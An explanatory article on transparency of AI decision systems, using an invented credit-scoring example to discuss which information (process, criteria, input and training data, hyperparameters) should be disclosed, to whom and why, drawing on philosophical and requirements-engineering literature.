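# Transparency of AI systems: disclosing the decision process, reasoning, criteria, input data, training data and hyperparameters

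## What transparency means for an AI system and what can be disclosed

The transparency of an AI system is the degree to which the people concerned can get and understand the information they need about the system and its decisions. Demand for it dates back to the 1970s, when lenders began to score consumer credit automatically and borrowers wanted to know what went into the scores. Explainability is the part of transparency that concerns making a system's behaviour, or one particular output, understandable to a given person. A company can publish a lot about its system without helping a rejected applicant understand the decision.

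Most ethics guidelines for AI call for transparency. *Artificial Intelligence* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) reviews the contents of 84 guidelines from companies, governments and other bodies. Transparency was the most common principle, appearing in 73 of them, followed by justice and fairness in 68. No principle appeared in all 84. A smaller comparison, *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), lists "transparency, openness" for 15 guidelines.

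The figure of 73 shows that issuers widely agree on the word "transparency", but they agree rather little on what organisations should disclose. The reviewers grouped eight codes under that word: transparency, explainability, explicability, understandability, interpretability, communication, disclosure and "showing". Jobin and colleagues found great variation in what issuers wanted organisations to communicate. Some wanted to know whether AI was in use at all, while others wanted the source code, the uses of data, the system's limitations, the person responsible or the sums invested. Issuers also favoured different means. Calls for audits came mainly from data protection offices and non-profits, while proposals for technical solutions came mostly from the private sector.

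Leslie (2019), in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, a guide for the British public sector, separates process transparency (how people designed and implemented the system) from outcome transparency (how and why it produced a given result, and whether that result is justifiable). ISO (2025), the international standards body, published a taxonomy of the "information elements" that transparency can require and their relevance to different stakeholders. Six items cover most of what a practitioner needs to disclose: the decision-making process, the reasoning, the decision criteria, the input data, the training data and the hyperparameters.

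### From training to a decision

Many AI systems contain a model that learns its rule from data instead of following one written by hand. The developer (whoever builds or trains the model) first collects training data, the examples from which the system learns before it is used. For a lender, these might be records of past loans, each with facts about the borrower and whether the borrower repaid. The developer also chooses a form for the model, in effect a formula with blanks. The numbers that fill the blanks are called parameters, or weights.

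In a common method of training, the parameters start at roughly arbitrary values. A training algorithm runs the examples through the formula, measures how far the predictions fall from the recorded outcomes, shifts each parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. Before training begins, the developer chooses settings called hyperparameters, such as how large each shift is (the learning rate), how many examples the algorithm handles at a time (the batch size), and how many passes it makes over the data. Developers sometimes choose these by trying many values and keeping the best.

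Then a deployer, which may be the same company, uses the model to serve people or make decisions about them. These people are the affected persons. The input data are facts about a new case. The model turns them into an output, and the deployer's rules and staff turn that output into a decision about the affected person.

The following lender, applicant and numbers are invented. The lender's model is a short sum:

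Score = 300 + 4 × income (in thousands of euros) − 50 × missed payments − 2 × debt ratio (in percentage points)

The lender approves applicants with a score of 360 or more. The numbers 300, 4, 50 and 2 are parameters learned in training, while the lender chose the threshold of 360 itself. An applicant with an income of 40 thousand euros, one missed payment and a debt ratio of 35 per cent scores 300 + 160 − 50 − 70 = 340, so the lender refuses the loan.

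Real credit scoring can look fairly similar. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) reports that the American scoring company FICO trains credit models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason. Logistic regression uses a curve to convert a weighted sum into a probability.

### Six questions about one refusal

The applicant, or someone acting for the applicant, can ask six different things:

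- Decision-making process: what happened between the application and the refusal, and did any person look at it?
- Reasoning: what actually led to a score of 340 in this case?
- Decision criteria: which factors count, with what weights, towards what target, and where is the line?
- Input data: what did the lender have on record about the applicant when it calculated the score?
- Training data: from whose past loans did the weights come?
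- Hyperparameters: which settings did the developer choose for the training run?

The decision-making process is the broadest of these objects, covering everything that leads from a case to a decision, including the model's computation and the rules and people around it. Decision criteria are the standards a system has been given or has learned for making decisions, and the same criteria apply to every applicant. Reasoning consists of the considerations or steps that actually led from the input to a particular output.

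Many explanations of AI outputs are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them afterwards without reading the model's own rule directly. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation accurately describes what produced the output, and a plausible explanation can have very little of it. Written reasoning, the step-by-step text that a language model produces before or alongside its answer, may also be unfaithful.

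### Why one disclosure does not yield the rest

Suppose the lender shows the applicant the record and the score, and nothing else. The applicant now knows that 40, 1 and 35 went in and that 340 came out. With the four parameters unknown, that is one equation:

a + 40b − c − 35d = 340

Infinitely many scorecards satisfy it. One starts at 425, subtracts 50 for each missed payment and 1 for each percentage point of debt ratio, and ignores income. To recover the true formula from scores alone, the applicant would need the records of at least four people with suitably different figures. The applicant would also have to know beforehand that the formula is a plain sum, and would still not learn the threshold.

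Publishing the formula instead lets applicants work out what they should score, but it doesn't show them what the lender has on file. If the one missed payment belonged to somebody else, the correct score would be 390 and the lender would have approved the loan.

The formula and the record are enough to calculate the score, but they don't show why a missed payment lowers it by 50 points and not 20. The past loans may date from a recession, or may cover only customers whom the lender had already judged safe. Many different data sets would give the same four numbers, so nobody can infer the data from the weights. The same loans can also give different weights under a different learning rate or number of passes, especially in complex models. Even someone who had the training data, the hyperparameters and the finished formula could miss a rule by which staff reject certain applications before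 anyone calculates a score.

Criteria and reasoning are the closest to being the same thing, but only because the loan formula is so simple. Multiplying the weights by the applicant's record shows the considerations in the case. A large neural network passes its inputs through many layers of small weighted sums. Its weights are millions of numbers, and a reader can't find anything like a consideration in them. Leslie makes this point with the "mathematical glass box". Any model, even a deep network with a hundred million parameters, is a closed system of computable operations and is completely transparent in that formal sense. But someone with access to all of it could check every step and still not know why an applicant failed.

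### Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity

That gap between access and understanding has more than one cause. In *How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms*, Jenna Burrell examined mechanisms that classify and rank people and things, such as loan qualification and credit scoring, and distinguished three forms of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. The second is technical illiteracy, where people receive the information but lack the training to read it. The third comes from machine learning itself, which combines a very large number of factors at once in ways that do not match how people reason and find meaning.

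In the loan case, the lender might keep the weights as a trade secret, publish them to an applicant who has never heard of a debt ratio, or replace the sum with a network that weighs thousands of factors. These problems need different remedies. A lender can end secrecy by publishing the weights, whether by choice or because a law requires it. An applicant who lacks expertise needs a plain-language explanation or an expert on their side. Neither publication nor expert help removes complexity, because the developer's own engineers face it too. An organisation therefore can't resolve a complaint about complexity by releasing more files.

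Opacity depends on the observer, including their expertise. Greif's *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* builds on the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if they do not then know all of its elements that matter for knowledge. Which elements matter varies with the person's interests, so a claim that a system is transparent is incomplete unless it specifies to whom.

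Greif also distinguishes between not understanding how a model operates and not understanding what it represents in the world. How the loan formula operates is perfectly clear, since anyone can multiply by 50. What it represents may still be unclear, because nobody can tell from the number whether a missed payment reflects unwillingness to pay or a month in hospital.

### Lipton: when is the model itself transparent?

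Lipton focuses more on the model than on its audience. He distinguishes transparency, which concerns how the model works, from post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else people can learn from it. He identifies three separate notions of transparency.

Simulatability applies to the model as a whole and means that a person can take the input data and the parameters and, in reasonable time, go through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Decomposability applies to the model's parts and means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency applies to the learning algorithm. For a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum, mathematicians can prove that training will arrive at a unique solution, even on new data. Lipton wrote in 2016 that no such guarantee was available for deep learning.

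The loan formula is simulatable because a person can work through it by hand. But linear models are not always more transparent than neural networks, as much of Lipton's paper argues. A weighted sum with ten thousand terms is too long for anyone to work through, while a compact neural network might not be. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, can be enormous even though each case passes through only a few of them. It may therefore be easy to simulate for one applicant but too large to understand as a whole.

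Decomposability is fragile as well, because a feature's weight depends on which other features the model includes. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk can give vaccination a positive or negative weight depending on whether it also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Similarly, "50 points per missed payment" applies to a formula that also contains income and debt ratio. If the developer removed the debt ratio and retrained the model, the 50 would probably change.

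Later writers use Lipton's terms in different ways. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the three notions as nested levels, so a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This does not follow from Lipton's definitions, because a developer could have found 300, 4, 50 and 2 by a trial-and-error search with no guarantees, and a person could still work through the finished formula in a minute. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses "algorithmic transparency" to mean an open mathematical path from input to output, which is closer to Lipton's simulatability.

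Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, explain the three notions to readers in education and illustrate simulatability with an imaginary system that predicts who will fail a physics exam. After publication, they had to add footnotes because they had swapped Lipton's terms "interpretability" and "explainability". A vendor who promises algorithmic transparency may therefore mean the scoring formula or the training method, so the buyer has to ask which.

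### Creel: algorithm, code and run

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel sets aside opacity caused by secrecy or lack of expertise and considers only the opacity that skilled people still face. She distinguishes three forms of transparency.

Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm a program carries out, that is, the high-level rules by which it turns input into output. Structural transparency means knowing how the code implements that algorithm. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey already knew the algorithm when they ran the same model through two standard software packages, but the comparison exposed coding errors that their field had been unaware of. Run transparency means knowing how the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input data. Creel's example is a telescope on a balloon, where cosmic rays flip bits in the stored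 data, which reading the algorithm or the code would not reveal.

Creel argues that any of the three kinds of transparency can be present without the others, and the loan example shows how. The published formula gives functional transparency. But if the code stores a blank debt ratio as zero, an applicant with the same income and the same missed payment who left that field empty would score 410 and get the loan, and the formula would not reveal this. The figures 40, 1 and 35 are details of the run.

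Creel also finds Lipton's simulatability too weak as it stands, because following one input to one output shows only that one path is clear. A model can have a few paths that are easy to follow and many that are impenetrable. The six objects fit her three forms roughly as follows.

| Object of disclosure | Nearest form in Creel | Where the fit is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-making process | All three | Leaves out the staff and house rules around the program |
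| Reasoning | Functional, for one decision, and run | Falls between a general rule and a single occasion |
| Decision criteria | Functional | The target and the threshold may be policy and not part of the learned rule |
| Input data | Run | Good fit, though run transparency also covers hardware |
| Training data | Run | The data belong to the training run, not to the run that scored the applicant |
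| Hyperparameters | Functional, for the learning algorithm, and run | Creel does not discuss them; they describe how training went |

Creel notes that a machine learning system contains at least two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that the system learns, and that functional transparency refers to both. A developer can therefore describe the training method in full and claim functional transparency without telling applicants the criteria the system uses to assess them.

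Training data are classed under run transparency because of an example from Google. Researchers there made pictures of the features that an image-recognition network associated with the label "dumbbell", and the pictures contained arms as well as weights. The researchers suspected that the network had perhaps never been trained on an image of a dumbbell without an arm holding it. The pictures did reveal a fact about the training data. But in a loan case, run transparency would then cover both the applicant's own record and the records of thousands of earlier borrowers. Those borrowers' privacy is a separate matter, and the deployer may never have seen their files.

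None of the six objects is specific to structural transparency. The decision-making process includes source code, which some of the guidelines counted by Jobin and colleagues asked for. It also includes the loan officer who might have overruled the 340, but none of Creel's three forms covers that person because Creel's subject is the computation.

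## Deciding what must be disclosed, to whom and why

The lender in the loan example could disclose any of the six objects, but which ones it must disclose depends on what the disclosure is for. *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools* (Hayes, van de Poel and Steen, 2022) defines something as transparent when relevant and understandable information about it is available and accessible to a particular audience, and is enough for that audience's purpose. The same file can therefore make a model transparent to an auditor checking error rates, but not to an applicant who wants to qualify next year.

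Hayes and colleagues also distinguish openness, which is an attitude, from transparency, which is a state of affairs. A leak can therefore create transparency that the lender never intended.

Jongepier and Keymolen observe in *Explanation and agency* that research on explainable AI has concentrated on what explanations are and how to build them into systems, and has paid much less attention to why anyone should be entitled to this information. The philosophers who address that question give different answers, and each answer leads to a different list of disclosures.

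### Transparency as a means to other principles

Turilli and Floridi (2009), in *The ethics of information transparency*, call transparency a "pro-ethical condition" rather than an ethical principle in itself, meaning that it can enable or impair ethical principles. For example, a computer that notifies its user of a new e-mail discloses information, but this usually has no ethical consequences.

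Some principles, such as informed consent and safety, depend on people having information. Nobody can give informed consent without knowing what they are agreeing to. When Ford recalled 13 million Firestone tyres in 2001 because they were prone to blow-outs, drivers' safety depended on the public hearing about it. Other principles, such as privacy, anonymity and copyright, limit who may see, use or store information. Disclosure helps with these by telling people what the limits are, as when a consent form states who will have access to a patient's data.

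Disclosure can also impair the same principles if it is false, partial or excessive. Turilli and Floridi give the example of Enron, an energy company whose accounts were comprehensible but false. They reject both full disclosure and full secrecy as general policies, and leave organisations to weigh the consequences case by case.

Their more demanding claim is that an organisation should also disclose how it produced the information. A reader of a financial statement can hardly tell whether it came from honest practice without knowing how the company collected and interpreted the figures. Software now does part of that work, so a description of what the staff do is incomplete. In the loan example, the score of 340 is information that the lender produced. To judge whether it is accurate and fair, someone needs to know where the lender got the record, which past loans were used to set the weights,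 and how the code handles an empty field. The argument therefore supports disclosing the decision-making process, the input data and the training data, but hyperparameters only where they affect accuracy or fairness.

However, Turilli and Floridi write about the principles an organisation is committed to, so a lender that has committed to very little would seem to owe very little disclosure. Their argument also doesn't give the refused applicant a personal claim against the lender.

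### A right to explanation

Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, argues for such a claim. In one of her cases, the Washington, D.C. school system began using a complex, proprietary model in 2009 to help decide which teachers to fire. Teachers could not find anyone to explain the results.

In her view, the interest at stake is informed self-advocacy, a cluster of abilities that people need when an institution has power over them. They need to be able to represent their interests when somebody makes the rules, plan ahead and adjust their behaviour to those rules, and look back at a decision and contest it if it was mistaken or unfair.

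Vredenburgh takes her account of rights from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, for whom a right limits decision-makers' discretion. A proposed right must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, and do so better than the alternatives would. Its burdens must also be tolerable, meaning that nobody could reasonably reject the arrangement. The interest is weighty enough only in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid. Credit can qualify, since people in many societies need it to study or carry out their plans, but a film recommendation service presumably would not.

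The right covers two kinds of explanation, both of which concern general rules rather than how a particular decision was reached. A normative explanation gives the rule and the main reasons for it, for example that the lender deducts 50 points per missed payment because borrowers who missed payments have more often failed to repay. A causal explanation describes what generally leads to the outcome that the rule rewards, such as which financial habits lead borrowers to repay.

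Vredenburgh argues that evidence of unfairness is not enough, even if it might be easier to provide, and gives the case of Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. All the applications involved personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told Behm that he had scored "red", the lowest result, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants would not know what to do with such evidence. Somebody who loses a job over a credit score is unlikely to know that the employer used the score to judge trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful measure of it.

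The harder objection is the burden of giving people explanations they can use. A simple explanation may omit what the person needs, while only experts can use a detailed one. Tailoring explanations to each individual would oblige decision-makers to collect a lot of data and document every small step. Vredenburgh would require only a high-level description of the rules, which is Creel's functional transparency, and give people free access to experts who can help them use it. Welfare caseworkers used to do this job in Indiana. After the state automated its eligibility process in a pilot programme, people received denials for "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to call to find out which document was missing.

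When a system is too complex to describe accurately in simple rules, she considers the stakes. If a high-stakes decision distributes harms or entitlements and people cannot learn how to comply, the right rules out using the opaque system. If it distributes benefits, more abstract explanations are enough.

Knowing the rules may not be enough to let people correct mistakes. Vredenburgh describes an Australian government algorithm that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading a person's yearly income evenly across fortnights. It issued many mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal or irregular work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could contest their debts without an explanation of their individual case. But those people already knew when they had earned their money, whereas an applicant who knew the lender's formula still wouldn't know that a stranger's missed payment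 was on their file. So the interest in contesting mistakes supports disclosing input data as well, although Vredenburgh's proposal centres on rules. It hardly supports disclosing hyperparameters such as the learning rate, because applicants can't use them to plan.

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) object that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Vredenburgh partly agrees, accepting that an explanation of a denied benefit is no use without an appeals process, and that an institution sometimes does better to open more routes to a scarce good than to advise everyone on the only existing route. Some laws already give people a right to reasons for particular decisions, so the dispute is largely about how far such rights should extend.

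### Accountability and the limits of seeing

Accountability requires someone who must answer for what a system did and someone else who can judge the answer. Hayes and colleagues note that knowing about fault and causation helps people assign blame, and that knowing the training data can help reveal bias. Auditors, regulators and courts are mostly the ones who need information for these purposes, which are also the best reason to disclose hyperparameters. If a model fails because of a careless training run, an investigator who never sees the settings may blame the developer's mistake on the bank that used the model.

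In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford question whether being able to see a system is enough to know how it works and govern it, as people sometimes assume. They set out ten limitations of the transparency ideal and sketch forms of accountability that start from those limitations. A regulator may see the 50-point deduction but have no power to change it, and an applicant who receives 300 pages of documentation may be worse off than one who receives a single page. A duty to disclose therefore achieves little unless the recipient knows how to use the information and has the power to act on it.

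Applied to the loan example, the three arguments support the six objects unevenly.

| Object | Enabling other principles | Informed self-advocacy | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making process | Strong, since it shows how the score came about | Moderate, mainly for finding where to appeal | Strong, since it shows who was responsible |
| Reasoning | Depends on the principle | Moderate, since rules often suffice | Strong when someone disputes one decision |
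| Decision criteria | Strong for fairness | Strong | Strong |
| Input data | Strong for accuracy, but privacy restricts the audience | Strong for correcting errors | Strong |
| Training data | Strong for fairness, but privacy and copyright restrict the audience | Weak | Strong for auditors and regulators |
| Hyperparameters | Weak unless they affect accuracy or fairness | Very weak | Moderate, for technical auditors |

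### When proven accuracy matters more

Medicine offers good reasons to doubt that explanation should come first. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. Plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Where knowledge of causes is this incomplete, careful testing is a better basis for trust than a convincing explanation. On this view, a hospital that chooses a less accurate diagnostic model because doctors can follow it puts patients at risk. Regulators should instead restrict each system to tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate.

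Both sides of this debate can cite a neural network that researchers trained to predict deaths from pneumonia. It ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than others because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept their death rate down. A hospital that used the ranking to decide who needed treatment could have sent home some of the patients at greatest risk. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that let them find and adjust the weight for asthma.

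Defenders of accuracy reply that the network was right about the risk of death under standard care and would have been wrong only as a guide to who needed that care. To avoid that mistake, a hospital has to know what the training data recorded and which decision the tests covered. Their argument therefore makes it more important to disclose the training data, the target and the test results, and less important to disclose the reasoning behind each output.

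It also applies poorly to credit. Doctor and patient both want the right diagnosis, but lender and applicant can have opposed interests, and high average accuracy doesn't help an applicant whose record contains another person's missed payment. Even in medicine, a hospital may be able to keep an accurate but opaque model and add an explanation to it. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that such explanations, though approximate, can improve users' functional understanding, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions.

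In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) disputes that there is a general "black box problem". In her view, people mistake interpretability, which is one possible solution, for the problem, and should discuss their actual ends instead. If the worry is discrimination, comparing refusal rates and errors across groups may reveal more than a formula everyone can read. Muralidharan and Savulescu similarly argue that justifiability serves the usual goals of transparency, including procedural fairness, trustworthiness and contestability, better than transparency does.

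These critics are right that a readable model isn't an end in itself, but an applicant can't check a justification without some information. If the lender defends its 50-point deduction by claiming that missed payments predict default, somebody outside the lender needs to see the evidence. Asking first what disclosure is for changes what the lender should disclose and to whom, but much of the duty to disclose remains.

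### Are machines held to a higher standard than people?

Before lenders used models, loan officers made the decisions, and they weren't very transparent either. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers can be. Zerilli and colleagues review evidence that much human decision-making has serious transparency problems, and argue that in some respects AI does little worse, or even better.

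Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the double standard argument to two premises in order to reject it. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, give two arguments for a double standard and specify two kinds of situation in which algorithms should meet the higher standard.

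The second premise looks weaker. If a loan officer's thinking is as hidden as the workings of a neural network, it could follow that both should be more transparent. The right Vredenburgh defends binds human bureaucracies as well as algorithms, and she holds that the requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict because algorithms are less burdensome to explain.

A lender can also rerun its model without the missed payment and get an exact answer of 390, while an officer can only guess what they would have decided. A faulty model makes the same mistake with every applicant, while ten officers will probably make different ones. These practical differences are reasons to ask more of a model where disclosure is easy and reliable, even if the model is no more opaque than the officer. Zerilli and colleagues' point still counts against demands that no decision-maker could meet, such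 as a complete account of everything that influenced a decision.

### Turning the duty into a requirement

The requirement "the system must be transparent" is too vague for an engineer to implement or an auditor to check. Researchers in requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that specifies what a system must do, have tried to make it precise. Köhl and colleagues proposed in 2019 that a requirement should name the system, the target group, the context, and the aspect of the system that the group needs to understand. Chazette and colleagues revised this in 2021 by adding an explainer, the person or program that provides the information. Under their definition, a system is explainable only if the explainer's information enables the target group to understand that aspect in that context, so publishing a document that its intended readers can't follow is not enough.

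Balasubramaniam, Kauppinen and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency and Explainability of AI Systems*, used these components to analyse the published AI ethics guidelines of 16 organisations, most of them Finnish. Nine provided professional services or software, five sold to consumers and two were public bodies. Fourteen of the 16 had guidelines on transparency, and 13 of those treated explainability as part of it.

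The guidelines covered some components in fairly specific terms and others hardly at all. Seven organisations said they should explain their AI to customers, and four said users. Five wanted to explain the data their systems used, four the inputs and outputs, and only two the limitations. The contexts given for explanations were using, building, testing and auditing a system. Only two organisations mentioned who or what should do the explaining. One suggested AI that explains itself, and the other suggested unspecified explainability tools.

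Such guidelines can easily leave out a refused applicant. If a software company sells a scoring model to a bank, the bank is the customer and its staff are the users, but the person the bank refuses is neither. The guidelines were also statements of intent, and Balasubramaniam and colleagues acknowledge that they may not reflect what the organisations do.

This analysis led to a one-sentence template modelled on the "user stories" that software teams write. It names the addressee, then the aspect to be explained, the system, the explainer and the context. For the applicant, it might read: "As a refused applicant, I want an explanation of the criteria of the credit-scoring system from a loan officer when I receive the refusal."

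The follow-up, *Transparency and explainability of AI systems* (2023), tried out the components and the template in interviews and a workshop with practitioners from the company Solita, and drew up a set of good practices. It concerns how practitioners define requirements, not whether the resulting explanations help the people who receive them.

They modelled the template on the user story, which ends with "so that" and a benefit, but they left this ending out. Every argument for disclosure depends on its purpose, so it makes sense to restore the ending. The table does so for three people with an interest in the invented loan decision.

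| | Refused applicant | Bank auditor | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | The scoring model and the staff decision that followed | The model, its code and the house rules | The lender's whole lending process, across all applicants |
| Aspect | The record, the criteria and what led to 340 | The formula, the threshold, staff overrides, training data and hyperparameters | The target, error rates by group, the source of the training data and the house rules |
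| Explainer | A loan officer, or an independent adviser | The developer and the head of lending | The lender, with the auditor's findings |
| Context | On receiving the refusal, while an appeal is still possible | Before launch and at each review | At routine supervision, or when complaints suggest unfair refusals |
| So that | The applicant can correct the record, appeal or plan a new application | The bank can find faults and establish who must fix them | The regulator can detect unlawful or harmful lending and order changes |

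A team would write a separate requirement for each aspect, because each needs its own test. For example, one test would check whether applicants can find a wrongly recorded missed payment, and another whether they can say how many points it took off their score.

ISO/IEC 12792, a taxonomy of information elements, can help in choosing which aspects of a system to disclose. A bank and its supplier can use it to agree on what "training data" means in a contract, and to check whether they have overlooked an element that matters to regulators but not to them. The taxonomy doesn't settle how much of each element to disclose, but another standard, IEEE 7001, defines graded levels of transparency.

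### What users, builders and policymakers ask for

An organisation can also ask people what they want to know. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 400 people about generative AI. The sample contained 250 end-users, 94 builders (developers and product staff) and 56 policymakers. The researchers recruited most of the end-users and builders through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and most of the policymakers through personal networks.

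Respondents rated the importance of 13 features and reported whether a generative AI tool they used offered each one. The six user-facing features were AI labels, plain-language explanations, confidence indicators, usage limits, source citations, and system prompts (the standing instructions that guide a model's responses). The seven governance features were training data information, public documentation, reporting on social and environmental impacts, independent audits, benchmarks, privacy policies, and means of recourse.

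Smith and colleagues calculated each gap by converting the importance rating to a scale of 0 to 100 and subtracting the percentage of respondents who reported that the feature was available. End-users, policymakers and builders all rated the features as highly important, with averages between 82 and 84, but availability was about 47 per cent for end-users, 60 for policymakers and 65 for builders. The paper's text gives mean gaps of 35 points for end-users, 22 for policymakers and 17 for builders, while a figure note gives 35.6, 23.0 and 19.4. End-users have the largest gap in both sets. Only 28 per cent of them reported that current practices reflect their needs very well, compared with 53 per cent of builders and 49 per cent of policymakers.

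Confidence indicators had gaps of 55 points among end-users, 29 among builders and 30 among policymakers. Training data information and system prompts also had large gaps in every group. A published document may not count as available if people don't know it exists. Only 29 per cent of end-users knew of system cards, the documents in which developers describe an AI system and its risks, compared with 73 per cent of builders and 68 per cent of policymakers.

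The sizes of the gaps should be interpreted with caution. Each gap compares a rating with a percentage, so a gap of 35 doesn't mean that 35 per cent of needs go unmet. Smith and colleagues also measured perceived availability and left out "don't know" answers, which were common for governance features. Of the 400 respondents, 121 did not know whether independent audits were available, compared with between 10 and 35 for each user-facing feature. The differences between groups are more informative than the size of any one gap.

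Priorities also changed with the situation. Respondents chose the three most useful features in a low-stakes scenario and then in a higher-stakes one that matched their role. Among end-users, the share choosing usage limits rose from 12 to 44 per cent when the scenario concerned a health question. Among builders choosing between models for a product, the share who picked at least one governance feature rose from 56 to 77 per cent. Policymakers judging a chatbot's answer for a policy briefing did not shift towards governance features. Smith and colleagues infer that the task matters as well as the stakes. The survey can't separate the two well, because the builders' scenario changed both at once.

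Privacy was among the top concerns of all three groups, yet only 11 per cent of end-users put it in their top three for the health question. A lender that asks its customers only general questions may therefore misjudge what they want to know when it refuses them a loan. The survey's 13 features also leave out hyperparameters and the record that a system holds about an individual. That record matters a lot to a loan applicant, but less to someone asking a chatbot a question.

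### Secrecy claims and different audiences

A lender may refuse to publish its criteria, claiming that applicants would game the system or competitors would copy it. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that courts and regulators should not take such claims at face value. They treat public bodies, and some private decision-makers, as agents of the public. A principal-agent problem arises when an agent's interests differ from those of the people it acts for and it can pursue them unobserved. A lender might keep its model secret to protect a real innovation or to hide a cheap and biased design, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

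They define gaming narrowly, as socially undesirable behaviour that leads to an unwarranted positive outcome. An applicant who moves a debt to a relative's account for a week before applying is gaming the formula, but one who starts paying on time after learning that missed payments lower the score by 50 points is making a change the lender should welcome.

They propose using a system's error profile, meaning how its errors are distributed across types of error and groups of people, to judge when secrecy deserves suspicion. A lender can publish error rates without revealing its formula. If the errors fall much more heavily on one group, or if one type of error is much more common than the other, the law should presume that the lender must disclose more unless the lender can rebut that presumption. Suppose the lender wrongly refuses 20 per cent of reliable borrowers but wrongly approves only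 2 per cent of unreliable ones. That pattern might be defensible, but it also suits the lender, which bears the loss on an unpaid loan but little of the harm to a person it wrongly refuses. The 20 per cent figure would be hard to establish, however, because lenders rarely find out whether the people they refused would have repaid.

Cofone and Strandburg distinguish three overlapping audiences: the people the system makes decisions about, the public, and competitors. Because each would use the information differently, they favour disclosure that is staged, partial, made through an intermediary, or limited to selected audiences. They also argue that, even where worries about gaming or trade secrets are legitimate, regulators can ordinarily require disclosure of key design parameters and the characteristics of the training data. Auditors and regulators need this information, though applicants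 have little direct use for it.

For the loan, the applicant might receive the record, the score and the reasons, while the auditor sees the full formula in confidence and the public sees the error rates. The overlap between these audiences limits how well this works. Four suitable records with their scores can be enough to recover such a simple formula, and a competitor could get them from a handful of applicants, so the lender can't expect the formula to stay secret if every applicant receives their record and score.

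## Stating the decision procedure and its criteria

The lender has to write down its criteria before it can disclose them. A usable statement covers the scoring formula, what the score predicts, which factors the model may use, where the threshold lies, what staff check and who can override the result. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) provides a template for such statements. Its guidance includes a worked example about a fictional council that uses software to allocate school places.

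The council describes the procedure in order. The software recommends a school for each of about 3,000 children a year and shows the case officer how different factors contributed. The admissions team checks the recommendations, schools review their own lists, and a director approves the result before families hear anything. Officers can override the software. Parents have two weeks to appeal, and an appeal is likely to succeed only if the council applied its admissions criteria incorrectly. Stating this limit is useful because parents can then see that an appeal is the wrong place to challenge the criteria themselves.

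The guidance suggests about 150 words for this part of the record, written for non-technical readers. Most teams need three to five hours to write a whole record once they have the information, though collecting it from suppliers can take longer.

The invented lender could state its procedure like this:

| Element | The lender's statement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Whether a borrower will fall three months behind within two years | Lender's choice |
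| Permitted factors | Income, missed payments and debt ratio | Lender's choice |
| Weights | Start at 300, add 4 per thousand euros of income, subtract 50 per missed payment and 2 per percentage point of debt ratio | Training on past loans |
| Threshold | Approve at 360 or more | Lender's choice |
| Human review | A loan officer looks at every application that scores from 330 to 359 | Lender's choice |
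| Override | The officer may approve such an application and must record why | Lender's choice |
| Appeal | A second officer reconsiders a refusal on request | Lender's choice |

The applicant's 340 fell within the review band, so an officer reviewed the application and upheld the refusal. If the lender had written only that "staff review borderline cases", the applicant wouldn't know whether 340 was borderline. The lender should also report how often officers override the score, as the fictional council does. If they approve one reviewed application in 500, the review rarely changes the outcome.

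### The target is a criterion too

The target is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose the lender trained its model on the same past loans to predict profit instead of repayment. A borrower who often pays late and incurs fees might then score higher than one who repays early. The formula could contain the same three factors, but different people would get loans.

The best-known example of this problem is an algorithm that health systems in the United States used to find patients with complex needs and offer them additional help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found from signs of uncontrolled illness that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted health care costs, not illness. Because Black patients had less access to care, health systems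 spent less on them, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of patients receiving extra help who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

Cost had looked like an effective stand-in for health by some measures of predictive accuracy. Publishing those measures, or the weights alone, would therefore not have exposed the problem. A plain statement that the score predicted the cost of care would have let a doctor ask whether cost was the same as need, but answering that question still required data on illness, broken down by race.

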